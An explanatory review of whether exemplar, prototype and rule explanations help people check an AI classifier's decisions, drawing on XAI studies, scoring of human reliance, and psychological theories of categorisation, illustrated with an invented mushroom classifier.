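# Exemplars, prototypes or rules: which explanations let people verify an AI's classifications

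## What does an auditor check, and what do exemplars, prototypes and rules show?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories. Most classifiers today learn from training examples, which are past cases with known labels, such as photographs of moles with their biopsy results or loan applications with their repayment records. Classifiers make mistakes, and the organisations that use them often let a person make the final decision. An auditor is the person who checks a classifier's decisions, and may be a lay user, a trained reviewer or an expert in the subject. Verification means deciding whether a classification is right.

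An AI's output alone gives an auditor little basis for checking it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods that attach an explanation to the output. An *exemplar* is an individual stored case, usually a labelled training example that resembles the one under review. A *prototype* represents a whole category or a cluster within it, and can be a real case, part of a case or an average. A *rule* assigns a category when named features meet a condition, in the form "if A and B, then X". Psychologists use the same three words in theories of how people form categories. Other formats include feature scores, which put a number on each feature's influence, and heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that most affected the output. Many experiments use one or the other as a comparison.

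### One decision in three formats

*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three experiments, with 410, 328 and 501 participants, in which people used a fallible identification app to help them judge whether mushrooms were edible. The researchers used only species with look-alikes, such as the edible parasol mushroom, which resembles the death cap, about 30 grams of which will kill. Their app displayed similar photographs and heatmaps but no prototypes or rules, so the version below is invented, and it is far too simple for identifying real mushrooms.

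Suppose the classifier receives four features: gill colour (white or brown), cap surface (smooth or scaly), whether the stem has a ring, and whether it has a cup at its base. A picker enters the features of a mushroom with white gills, a smooth cap, a ring and a cup, and the classifier outputs "poisonous".

| Format | What the auditor sees | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | Two past mushrooms labelled poisonous, both with white gills, a ring and a cup, one smooth and one scaly. A third, labelled edible, with white gills, a ring, a scaly cap and no cup. | Compare the new mushroom with each case and decide which similarities matter. |
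| Prototypes | A typical poisonous mushroom (white gills, smooth cap, ring, cup) and a typical edible one (brown gills, scaly cap, ring, no cup). | Judge typicality. The new mushroom matches the poisonous type on four features and the edible type on one. |
| Rule | "If the gills are white and the stem has a cup, then poisonous." | Test each condition on the mushroom, and decide whether the rule is true of mushrooms. |

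Only the rule explicitly mentions the cup. An attentive auditor could work out from the exemplars that the cup matters, because the two scaly mushrooms differ only in the cup and have opposite labels. The prototypes show overall resemblance but not which mismatch would be serious. Whether a case is an exemplar or a prototype depends on its role. A photograph of a death cap is an exemplar if it is included because it resembles this particular mushroom, and a prototype if it is included to represent death caps in general.

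van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, wrote explanations of both the rule and the example kind for a system that advises on insulin doses. Their sample rule gave thresholds: below 10 degrees a lower dose, above 30 degrees a normal one. Their sample examples described yesterday, when it was 7 degrees and the lower dose proved correct, and a day two months earlier, when it was 31 degrees and the normal dose did. They expected the rule to teach people how the system behaves, since it states the boundary outright, and the examples to be more persuasive, since a record of past success inspires confidence.

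Suppose the classifier labels a poisonous mushroom "edible". The mushroom has white gills, a scaly cap and a ring, and the picker entered "no cup" after cutting the stem above the soil and leaving the cup in the ground. If the rule is "if the stem has no cup, then edible", an auditor who checks it against the entered features will accept the classification, while one who examines the mushroom will see the cut stem and be unable to confirm the condition. The closest exemplar is misleadingly reassuring, because it matches all four entered features and has the label "edible". The scaly poisonous exemplar differs only in the cup, the part the picker left behind. The mushroom matches the edible prototype on three features and the poisonous one on two, a fit weak enough to justify a second look. With any of these explanations, the auditor still needs to know that cups can stay in the ground.

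### Predicting, judging and finding faults

An auditor holding the cut mushroom might have to predict the classifier's output, judge whether that output is right, or discover that the classifier misclassifies every mushroom cut above the soil. Studies of explanations often treat success at one of these tasks as evidence about the others.

In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the classifier's output on new cases, and researchers score the share predicted correctly. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) pairs this with counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes a feature to change the output. In verification, the person judges a single output. Looking for a systematic fault means examining the classifier as a whole, which is closer to what a regulator means by an audit.

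Someone who has learned the classifier's rule "no cup, then edible" will correctly predict its output for the cut mushroom. If she also takes the rule as a fact about mushrooms, she will accept the wrong answer. A mycologist may reject that answer at once without knowing how the classifier works. But to learn that cut stems cause the error, she would have to see several such errors together or think to test a cut stem.

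*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) states the distinction formally. Let *f* map each case *x* to its true category and *g* map it to the classifier's output. The classifier errs wherever *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*). Forward simulation tests a person's knowledge of *g*, while verification requires her to know where *g* differs from *f*, which even complete knowledge of *g* does not tell her. Chen and colleagues argue that most explanations derive from *g* alone. Such explanations can help a person understand the classifier, but they can't help her understand the true categories or the errors unless she brings some knowledge of the subject. Labelled exemplars seem to be a partial exception, because the true label of a past mushroom is a small piece of evidence about *f*.

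Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reach a related result from decision theory in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. An explanation computed from the features and the output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who sees all the features and already knows how they relate to the true categories. If it helps a real person, that is because people overlook features or weigh them badly, and how much it helps depends on the decision they have to make. Guo and colleagues would therefore value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, and they regard the ability to predict the output as a proxy. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) defends forward simulation more modestly, as a minimal requirement that need not carry over to how well the person and AI perform together.

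Experiments show that the same display can make people better at predicting a model's output and worse at correcting its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a simple linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients and others only its estimates. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output best. But when the model priced an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, too high, people who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than those who could not. In the last experiment, a line of text pointing out the unusual layout nearly eliminated this difference, which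 suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. The study did not test classification or any of the three formats, so it does not show which format is best.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested explanations closer to exemplars and rules. Their simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, which is rule-like without being a full if-then rule. People who had to predict the AI's answer were right 64% of the time with either explanation. In a separate experiment, people made the judgement themselves with the AI's answer in view. When that answer was wrong, they were correct 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists, a difference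 that the prediction task had not shown.

A classifier can have a systematic fault and still be right on every case an auditor happens to check. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs. Every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to output "wolf" for snow. A little less than half of the people who examined its outputs mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each image had driven the output, almost all did.

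Snow is easy to see and suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a harder test with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use after seeing heatmaps, scores for named concepts, the most influential training examples or only the classifier's outputs. In half of the conditions, the researchers told participants which spurious signals to look for. A spurious signal is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. None of the explanations, including the training examples, helped participants who weren't given this warning. When participants were warned, only the concept scores helped, and only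 for visible signals. The study did not test prototypes or rules.

### How to score verification

An auditor accepts or rejects an AI's decisions. Accepting a wrong decision is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*. Her performance depends on the share of wrong decisions she catches and the share of right decisions she rejects.

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 mushrooms into edible and poisonous and gets 80 right. With only two categories, an auditor who rejects an answer is choosing the other one, so the final score is the number of right answers the auditor accepts plus the number of wrong answers the auditor rejects.

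| Auditor | Wrong decisions caught (of 20) | Right decisions rejected (of 80) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Selective | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| Suspicious | 20 | 20 | 80% |

The auditor who accepts everything and the suspicious auditor have the same accuracy, although the first catches no errors and the second catches all of them. Agreement with the AI is no better a measure. The selective auditor agrees with the classifier on 75 mushrooms, but someone who rejected 25 at random would agree just as often and score about 65%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right moments. It excludes studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, for much the same reason.

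Final accuracy also depends on the classifier's own accuracy. If *p* is the classifier's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the auditor catches and *r* is the share of its right answers that she rejects, final accuracy is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. This exceeds *p* only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pr*. The selective auditor has *c* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.125. If she checked a classifier that is right 95% of the time, with the same *c* and *r*, final accuracy would be about 87%, well below the classifier's accuracy alone.

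*Complementary performance* means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. The selective auditor's 85% beats the classifier's 80%, but it is complementary only if she would have scored less than 85% unaided. A gain over the unaided person is, by itself, weak evidence that people checked the AI's answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a group of studies in which explanations raised people's accuracy but never above that of the AI, which was much better at the task than they were. People could have improved this way by accepting more of the AI's answers without checking any.

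With more than two categories, a person who catches an AI's error must still find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right on 10% of images in a task with 1,000 categories, and two people who can always tell whether it is right. With the AI's help, one person's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and the other's from 50% to 55%. They end up with different accuracy because one is better at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

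Splitting results by whether the AI was right can reveal patterns that are hidden in an average. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) splits 122 low-confidence items this way. A form of help that exposed people to the AI's own answers raised their accuracy well above the baseline on the 46 items the AI had answered correctly, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong.

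People can report more trust in an AI even when they miss more of its errors. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who made the judgement themselves rated their trust in the AI that listed ingredients at 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for the AI that showed similar plates, and 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. They also missed more of that AI's errors.

Fok and Weld object to scoring reliance by outcomes at all. If two loan applicants look identical on paper but one repays and the other defaults, it makes little sense to call trust in the same advice appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether people defer to the AI when it is likely to do better than those people would. The objection is strongest for forecasts. A mushroom, by contrast, is already poisonous or edible when the auditor looks at it, so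 the two error rates are a fair test for categories of that kind.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation produces complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer easily. A path drawn through a maze, for example, makes it easy to check that an exit exists. They tabulated 29 results from earlier studies and credited the explanation with complementary performance in five, all of which they judged to allow such checking. Because they made that judgement themselves, on results already published, the pattern supports the thesis but doesn't test it. Four of the five used written rationales and the other used maze paths. In the one result where the explanation was a set of similar past cases, people did achieve complementary performance, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

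## How are the three kinds of explanation produced, and do they match the classifier?

Some classifiers decide by the same comparison or rule that the auditor sees. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, finds the past cases most similar to the new one and outputs the most common label among them, so those cases are the reason for the output. A neural network computes its output from a large number of learned values, called parameters, and a separate program usually produces the explanation afterwards. Researchers call such an explanation *post hoc*.

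If a classifier decides by the rule "no cup, then edible", an auditor who finds that the rule is false can conclude that the classifier will misclassify every poisonous mushroom without a visible cup. If a separate program wrote that rule to explain a neural network, the fault may lie in the network or in the program. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier does. It differs from accuracy, because an explanation that perfectly describes a bad classifier has perfect fidelity.

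### Exemplars: similar cases and influential cases

A program finds nearest neighbours by representing each case as a list of numbers, measuring the distance from the new case to every training case, and showing the closest few with their labels. For the four-feature mushrooms, the distance can be the number of features that differ. The mushroom with white gills, a smooth cap, a ring and a cup is at distance 0 from the smooth poisonous exemplar, 1 from the scaly poisonous one, and 2 from the edible one, which is scaly and has no cup.

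Photographs are harder to compare. A program can compare them pixel by pixel, but two pictures of the same mushroom may differ in almost every pixel if the light changes. It can also compare a neural network's internal representations of the images, which are the numbers computed in one of its last layers. This measure is closer to what the classifier responds to, but the auditor sees only the photographs and has to guess why the network represents them similarly. Two photographs might be neighbours because both show a hand holding the mushroom, while the auditor thinks they match because of the caps.

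Images that look the same to people can be far apart in a network's internal representation. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, altered training photographs of dogs and fish too slightly for a person to notice. The change was under 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about as large as the average distance when measured in the network's internal representation. For 335 of the 591 test photographs that the network had classified correctly, they found a single training image whose alteration reversed the classification after they retrained the network's last layer. An auditor who saw one of those altered images as an exemplar would find nothing wrong with it.

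The main subject of their paper is a way of finding the training cases that most affected an output. The direct method is to delete a training case, retrain the classifier and see what changes, which takes too long with thousands of cases. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They use the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on a case. If *z* is one of *n* training cases and *t* is the case under review, deleting *z* changes the loss on *t* by approximately

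(1/*n*) · ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradients ∇*L*(*t*) and ∇*L*(*z*) list how the loss on each case responds to a small change in each parameter. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change, and so how strongly the other training cases limit any shift in the parameters. If the result is positive, deleting *z* would make the classifier do worse on *t*, so *z* was helpful, and if it is negative, *z* was harmful.

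The true label of a new case is unknown, so *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, defines the loss using the classifier's own output as the label. A positive score then means that the classifier would be less confident in that output without the training case.

An influential case does not have to resemble the case under review. When Koh and Liang's network correctly classified a photograph of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. An auditor who expected similar cases might mistake this for a malfunction. Koh and Liang also used influence to trace a fault in a simple model that predicted which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. Before training it, they removed 20 children who had not been readmitted, which left four children in the data, three of them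 readmitted. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from its coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when the researchers computed influence for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

These scores estimate the effect of removing a training case. Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the actual effects for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.86. That network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large ones. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) reports that the estimates can be inaccurate for groups of training cases, because removing many at once may change the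 parameters a lot. An auditor who suspects that a batch of bad labels caused an error therefore can't rely on adding up their scores.

### Prototypes: typical cases and typical parts

The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) distinguishes three uses of prototypes: to describe a dataset, to explain a finished model, and to build a model that uses them to make decisions. The auditor can't tell from a picture captioned "typical poisonous mushroom" which of these uses it serves.

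MMD-critic describes a dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, designed it to choose real cases as prototypes, along with "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. It needs a similarity function that gives a high number for two cases that are alike. The program then looks for prototypes that make the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) small. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) writes out the formula, which amounts to this:

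MMD² = (average similarity among prototypes) − 2 × (average similarity between prototypes and data) + (average similarity within the data)

The total rises with similarity among the prototypes, which discourages duplicates, and falls with similarity between the prototypes and the data. Suppose the data are eight identical brown mushrooms and two identical white ones, and similarity is 1 for a matching pair and 0 otherwise. The average similarity within the data is 0.68. A single brown prototype gives a total of 1 − 1.6 + 0.68 = 0.08 and a single white one gives 1 − 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.28, so the program chooses brown. It adds prototypes one at a time, always taking the case that lowers the total most. It then selects criticisms where the prototypes and the data differ most, favouring criticisms that differ from one another.

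*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows MMD-critic's results for CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. Many of the criticisms are aeroplanes on white backgrounds, and the survey concludes that most planes in CIFAR are in the sky and that the sky is important for the plane category. This is a fair description of the photographs, but it isn't evidence that a particular classifier relies on the sky, because MMD-critic can select the same cases without using any classifier's output. Kim and colleagues list similarity functions that depend on the model as future work. They also built a simple classifier that gives each new case the label of its nearest prototype, so its prototypes do determine its output.

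ProtoPNet makes prototypes part of a neural network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained it to identify 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells and describes each cell by a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. It measures the squared distance *d*² between each cell and each prototype, which is a list of the same length. Every species has ten prototypes.
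3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps each prototype's highest score anywhere in the image. If ε is negligible, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7 and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6.
4. It multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that an auditor can look at it. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against one of its wing. Across six network designs, the version with built-in prototypes was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version, and with two designs it was more accurate.

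Because the scores enter the sum that decides the species, an auditor can conclude that a high-scoring prototype contributed to the output, but not that it contributed for the reason she sees. The score measures the distance between two lists of numbers, and the picture of a woodpecker's head only illustrates one of them. She may see a matching beak where the network has matched a shade of red or a blurred edge. The highlighted rectangle can also mislead her, because the network's earlier layers combine neighbouring regions and a cell can carry information from outside the rectangle. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second method that explains ProtoPNet's prototypes after training, which suggests that the patches alone are not a sufficient explanation.

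Some of ProtoPNet's prototypes were patches of background. Chen, Li and colleagues can automatically remove such a prototype when its nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. A patch of sea could escape removal if sea appeared only behind gulls, much as snow appeared only behind wolves in the experiment with the deliberately bad classifier. The auditor would at least see the sea patch among the prototypes. Finding out how people judge matches between prototypes and images requires experiments with human raters.

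### Rules: surrogate trees and anchors

A classifier can consist of rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) points out that the whole set of rules then describes the model, while the rule that applies to a case explains that decision. An auditor who knows the subject can look for errors by reading the rules. For most images and text, however, no readable set of rules is accurate enough, so researchers use another kind of classifier and fit rules to it.

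One way to produce rules is to train a surrogate decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a category. The researcher collects cases, records the classifier's output for each, and trains the tree to reproduce those outputs instead of the true labels. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) limits the tree to three levels and defines its fidelity as the share of cases on which the tree and the classifier give the same output. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports fidelity of 88% to 91% for neural networks on six datasets. The researchers had trained these networks to behave like trees, so ordinary networks may well be harder to match.

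A surrogate tree that agrees with the classifier on 90% of cases can still leave out what an auditor most needs to know. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 of 100 mushrooms and the tree agrees with it on 90. All ten disagreements could fall among the classifier's 20 errors. With only two categories, the tree would be right on those ten, making it 90% accurate. An auditor who read the tree would find sensible rules but miss half of the classifier's errors.

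Overall fidelity is also a poor guide when one output is rare or one kind of mistake is worse than another, as *DeforestVis* (2023) notes. If a classifier outputs "poisonous" for 50 mushrooms out of 1,000, a surrogate that always outputs "edible" has a fidelity of 95%. An auditor should ask for the fidelity on each output separately.

A surrogate can fail in the opposite direction by missing what makes the classifier good. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied neural networks that predict quantities rather than classes. Some surrogates closely matched a network's predictions but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The warning also applies to classifiers, because a surrogate may agree with the network on the easy cases and differ on the few that need a more complicated decision.

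A surrogate can give the same outputs as the classifier for different reasons. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement on outputs external fidelity and distinguishes it from internal fidelity, which requires the surrogate to decide in the same way as the model. If every white-gilled mushroom in a sample has a smooth cap and every brown-gilled one has a scaly cap, a tree that uses cap texture can match a classifier that uses gill color on the whole sample. The two will then disagree on a scaly-capped mushroom with white gills.

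In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) object to surrogates of a whole model because people can't tell where the surrogate is faithful to the model. An anchor is a rule that explains one decision. When the rule applies, the classifier almost always gives the same output as it did in that decision. An anchor's *coverage* is the share of cases to which the rule applies, and its *precision* is the share of those cases on which the classifier gives the output being explained.

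Suppose the mushroom classifier outputs "poisonous" for the mushroom with white gills, a smooth cap, a ring and a cup. The program has 1,000 mushrooms to test candidate rules on. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition for "poisonous" | Mushrooms that meet it | Of these, classifier outputs "poisonous" | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White gills | 400 | 240 | 40% | 60% |
| White gills and a cup | 50 | 48 | 5% | 96% |
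| White gills, a cup and a smooth cap | 30 | 30 | 3% | 100% |

If the required precision is 95%, two of the rules qualify, and the program chooses "white gills and a cup" because it covers more cases. Precision measures how often a rule matches the classifier's output, so it would still be 96% if 12 of those 48 mushrooms were in fact edible.

With more features, there are too many possible rules to test them all, so the program starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, it generates cases that satisfy the rule, runs the classifier on them and estimates the rule's precision. It generates more cases for candidates that are hard to tell apart, then keeps the best ten and extends those. It returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach the required precision with high statistical confidence. According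 to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software for text looks for the shortest rule instead, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more.

Ribeiro and colleagues produced anchors for three classifiers on each of three datasets, on income, re-arrest and loans. Average precision on new cases was between 93.4% and 99.7%, but average coverage was between 1.1% and 28.6%. Coverage was lowest for a neural network that predicted re-arrest, where an anchor applied to about one case in ninety on average. A rule that is almost always right about the classifier may therefore leave nearly all of its behaviour unexplained. Ribeiro and colleagues report that ten well-chosen anchors could together cover about half of the cases.

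Coverage tends to be worst near the boundary between categories, where a small change in the case changes the output. In one example, a model gave a 57% probability that a man earned more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded features, so the rule did little more than describe him. An auditor can still learn from the rule's length that the decision was close. Coverage may also be worse for more complex classifiers. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found relatively high coverage for anchors on simpler models such as single decision trees, but not on LightGBM models, which are more complex combinations of trees.

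An anchor's precision also depends on the cases the program generated to test it. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the features in the rule fixed and take the other values from real cases. For photographs, they keep some parts of the image and lay them over a different picture, which produced images of beagles underwater and in the sky. *GANchors* (2019) objects that such images do not represent the model's training data. If so, the precision measured on them may be wrong for the photographs an auditor will see.

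An auditor who reads only the rule, without these numbers, can judge only how plausible it sounds. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people about the plausibility of rules in four domains. People did not generally prefer short rules, and in two of the domains they preferred longer ones. Each added condition narrows the set of cases a rule applies to, so a rule may become more convincing as it explains fewer cases. Participants judged only plausibility and did not check a classifier's decisions.

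### Written policies for language models

An organisation can have a language model classify posts under a written policy, such as "remove a post if it names a private person and gives their address". The model receives the policy as text, together with the post, and uses its parameters to produce a label. A post that meets both conditions is therefore not guaranteed to get the label "remove", as it would be if the classifier decided by that rule. The process can still look rule-based, because the policy existed before the decision and the model may quote it as the reason.

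An auditor therefore has to treat the policy as she would a surrogate. She can apply it by hand to a sample of posts and count how often her result matches the model's output. Where they differ, the model may have departed from the policy, or the policy may allow both answers because it uses a term with no sharp boundary, such as "private person".

The auditor can also derive a rule from the classifier's outputs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) does this for classifiers built on BERT, an older family of language models, in a study of gender bias. It derives how many examples are enough to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the extracted tree closely matches the classifier. If the tree uses gender and the organisation's policy never mentions it, the auditor has good reason to test pairs of cases that differ only in gender.

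## How do people themselves use rules, prototypes and exemplars?

An auditor's view of a label depends partly on how she would sort the case herself. Psychologists have studied how people sort things for more than sixty years, mostly by teaching students invented categories and recording which items they get wrong. They disagree about whether people apply a rule or compare an item with a typical member of each category (a prototype) or with particular members they remember (exemplars). In these theories, prototypes and exemplars are held in a person's memory, whereas an auditor reading an explanation sees them on a screen.

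### Three models of one judgement

Medin and Schaffer's *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) proposed that people classify from stored exemplars alone, and that a new item brings similar ones to mind. In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended this theory into the generalized context model (GCM). The handbook chapter *The generalized context model* (2012) explains that, under this model, people store the individual birds they have seen and classify a new animal by its similarity to them.

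1. The distance between the new item and a stored exemplar is *d* = Σ *w*ₖ|*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ|. Here *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ are the values of the two items on feature *k*, and *w*ₖ is the share of attention the person gives to that feature. The shares add up to 1.
2. The similarity between them is exp(−*c* · *d*), which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The number *c*, called sensitivity, sets how fast it falls.
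3. The probability that the person chooses category A is the item's total similarity to the exemplars of A, divided by its total similarity to all exemplars.

Suppose *c* is 1, and a new item is at distances 1 and 2 from the two exemplars of A and at distances 1 and 3 from the two exemplars of B. Its similarity to A is exp(−1) + exp(−2), or about 0.50, and its similarity to B is exp(−1) + exp(−3), or about 0.42. The probability of choosing A is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.42), or about 0.55. If *c* rises to 3, the more distant exemplars add very little to either similarity, and the probability drops to about 0.51 because the nearest exemplars of A and B are equally close.

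Attention can change the exemplar model's prediction a good deal. Suppose a picker remembers two poisonous mushrooms with cups and an edible one without, and then finds the poisonous mushroom whose cup stayed in the ground. If she attends equally to all four features and *c* is 4, the model gives a 67% chance that she calls it edible. If she attends only to the cup, the chance is 96%, and she behaves almost as if she were following the rule "no cup, then edible". Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, point out that an exemplar model with the best possible attention weights would classify just as the rule does. Psychologists therefore can't use ordinary correct answers to tell the theories apart, and have to design items for which the theories predict different answers.

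A prototype model compares an item with one central point per category. *Prototypes in the Mist* (Smith and Minda, 1998) tested a version in which an item's score is the sum of the attention weights of the features it shares with the prototype. With six equally weighted features, the model predicts that a person will classify an item correctly 83% of the time if it shares five features with the prototype and 67% of the time if it shares four. If the person guesses on a fifth of the trials, the 67% falls to 63%. The model also predicts that an unusual member of a category stays hard to classify however often the person sees it.

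The average can also describe a category badly. If the poisonous mushrooms in a group are either tiny or huge and the edible ones are medium-sized, the average poisonous mushroom is medium-sized and looks edible. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, notes that exemplar theories suit such categories, as well as categories with very different members, such as chairs.

According to a rule model, a person checks only the features named in the rule and therefore always gives the same answer to items that match on those features. Few people are that consistent, so one well-known model, RULEX, combines a simple rule with a memory for exceptions.

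### Six ways to divide eight objects

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study of how hard different categories are to learn. Three features with two values each, such as colour (black or white), shape (triangle or circle) and size (large or small), make eight objects. There are only six ways to divide them into two groups of four, if we count divisions that differ only by swapping features or values as the same.

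| Type | Objects in category A | What a learner has to use |
|---|---|---|
| I | All black objects | Colour |
| II | Black triangles and white circles | Colour and shape together |
| III | Large black objects and small triangles | Colour for large objects, shape for small ones |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the features black, triangular and large | The majority of three typical features |
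| V | Black objects, but with the small white circle in place of the small black circle | Colour, with one exception in each category |
| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of the features black, triangular and large | All three features, since changing any one changes the category |

People found Type I easiest and Type II next. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equally difficult, and Type VI was hardest. Type IV is a family-resemblance category, whose members share most of a set of typical features, but no single feature defines it.

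Overall similarity does not explain why Type II is easier than Type IV. Suppose a learner attends equally to the three features and each mismatch cuts similarity to a fifth. The GCM then predicts that she will be right about 72% of the time on Type II and 79% on Type IV, which is the wrong order. But size is irrelevant in Type II. If she shifts her attention from size to the other two features, with the same sensitivity, the prediction for Type II rises to 85%. Type IV has no irrelevant feature. So an exemplar theory can explain the order if people learn which features to attend to. A rule theory explains it more directly, because the rule for Type II, "black triangles and white circles", is short.

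The objects people classify also affect how fast they learn. *Comparing methods of category learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which 60 students learned Type II categories, some with the classic shapes and some with drawings of rocket ships. Students who saw the classic shapes learned significantly faster in the first two blocks of trials. Many students' accuracy jumped from poor to high, which suggests that they had found the rule. The experiment covered only Type II, so it can't show whether rocket ships would change the six types' order of difficulty.

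In all six types, a learner can name the features and say which values an object has. The psychologist Gregory Ashby and his colleagues have mostly studied features that vary continuously, and they distinguish two kinds of category. In a *rule-based* category, the best strategy is easy to put into words. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* (2014) gives the example of putting round objects in one group and square ones in another. In an *information-integration* category, the boundary combines several dimensions in a way that is hard to put into words. Suppose a line belongs to category A if its length in centimetres is greater than its tilt in tens of degrees. A 5 cm line belongs to A if it is tilted at 40 degrees, but not at 60. The boundary can be written as a formula, but someone looking at the lines has no natural way to compare a length with an angle and has to learn to sort them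 through practice.

*Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* also counts family-resemblance categories as lacking an easy rule. In such a category, most members might be small, most round and most shiny. This differs from information integration because a person can still be told to look for "at least two of the three" features.

Ashby and colleagues explain the difference with a theory called COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"). As Brumby and Hahn describe it, people begin with a strong bias towards rules they can put into words. The implicit system, which learns from practice, takes over only if it produces more correct answers than the verbal one over many trials. How people classify would then depend on the category.

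Others doubt that there are two systems. Nosofsky and Johansen showed that a single exemplar model could reproduce many results that had led psychologists to propose separate systems for rules, prototypes and exemplars, if attention and sensitivity could change with the task. But a good fit doesn't settle how many systems there are, because different theories can fit the same answers. *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization* (Maddox and Ashby, 1993) tested an exemplar model against one in which people learn only a boundary between categories. When each category had a normal distribution and the best boundary was linear, the two models fit the data about equally well.

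### From typical cases to remembered ones

Many earlier experiments had supported exemplar theories, but Smith and Minda suspected that this was partly because of how the experiments were designed. The categories were small, often with about four members each, and psychologists analysed only people's responses at the end of a long training session. By then, participants had seen every member many times and could have memorised them all.

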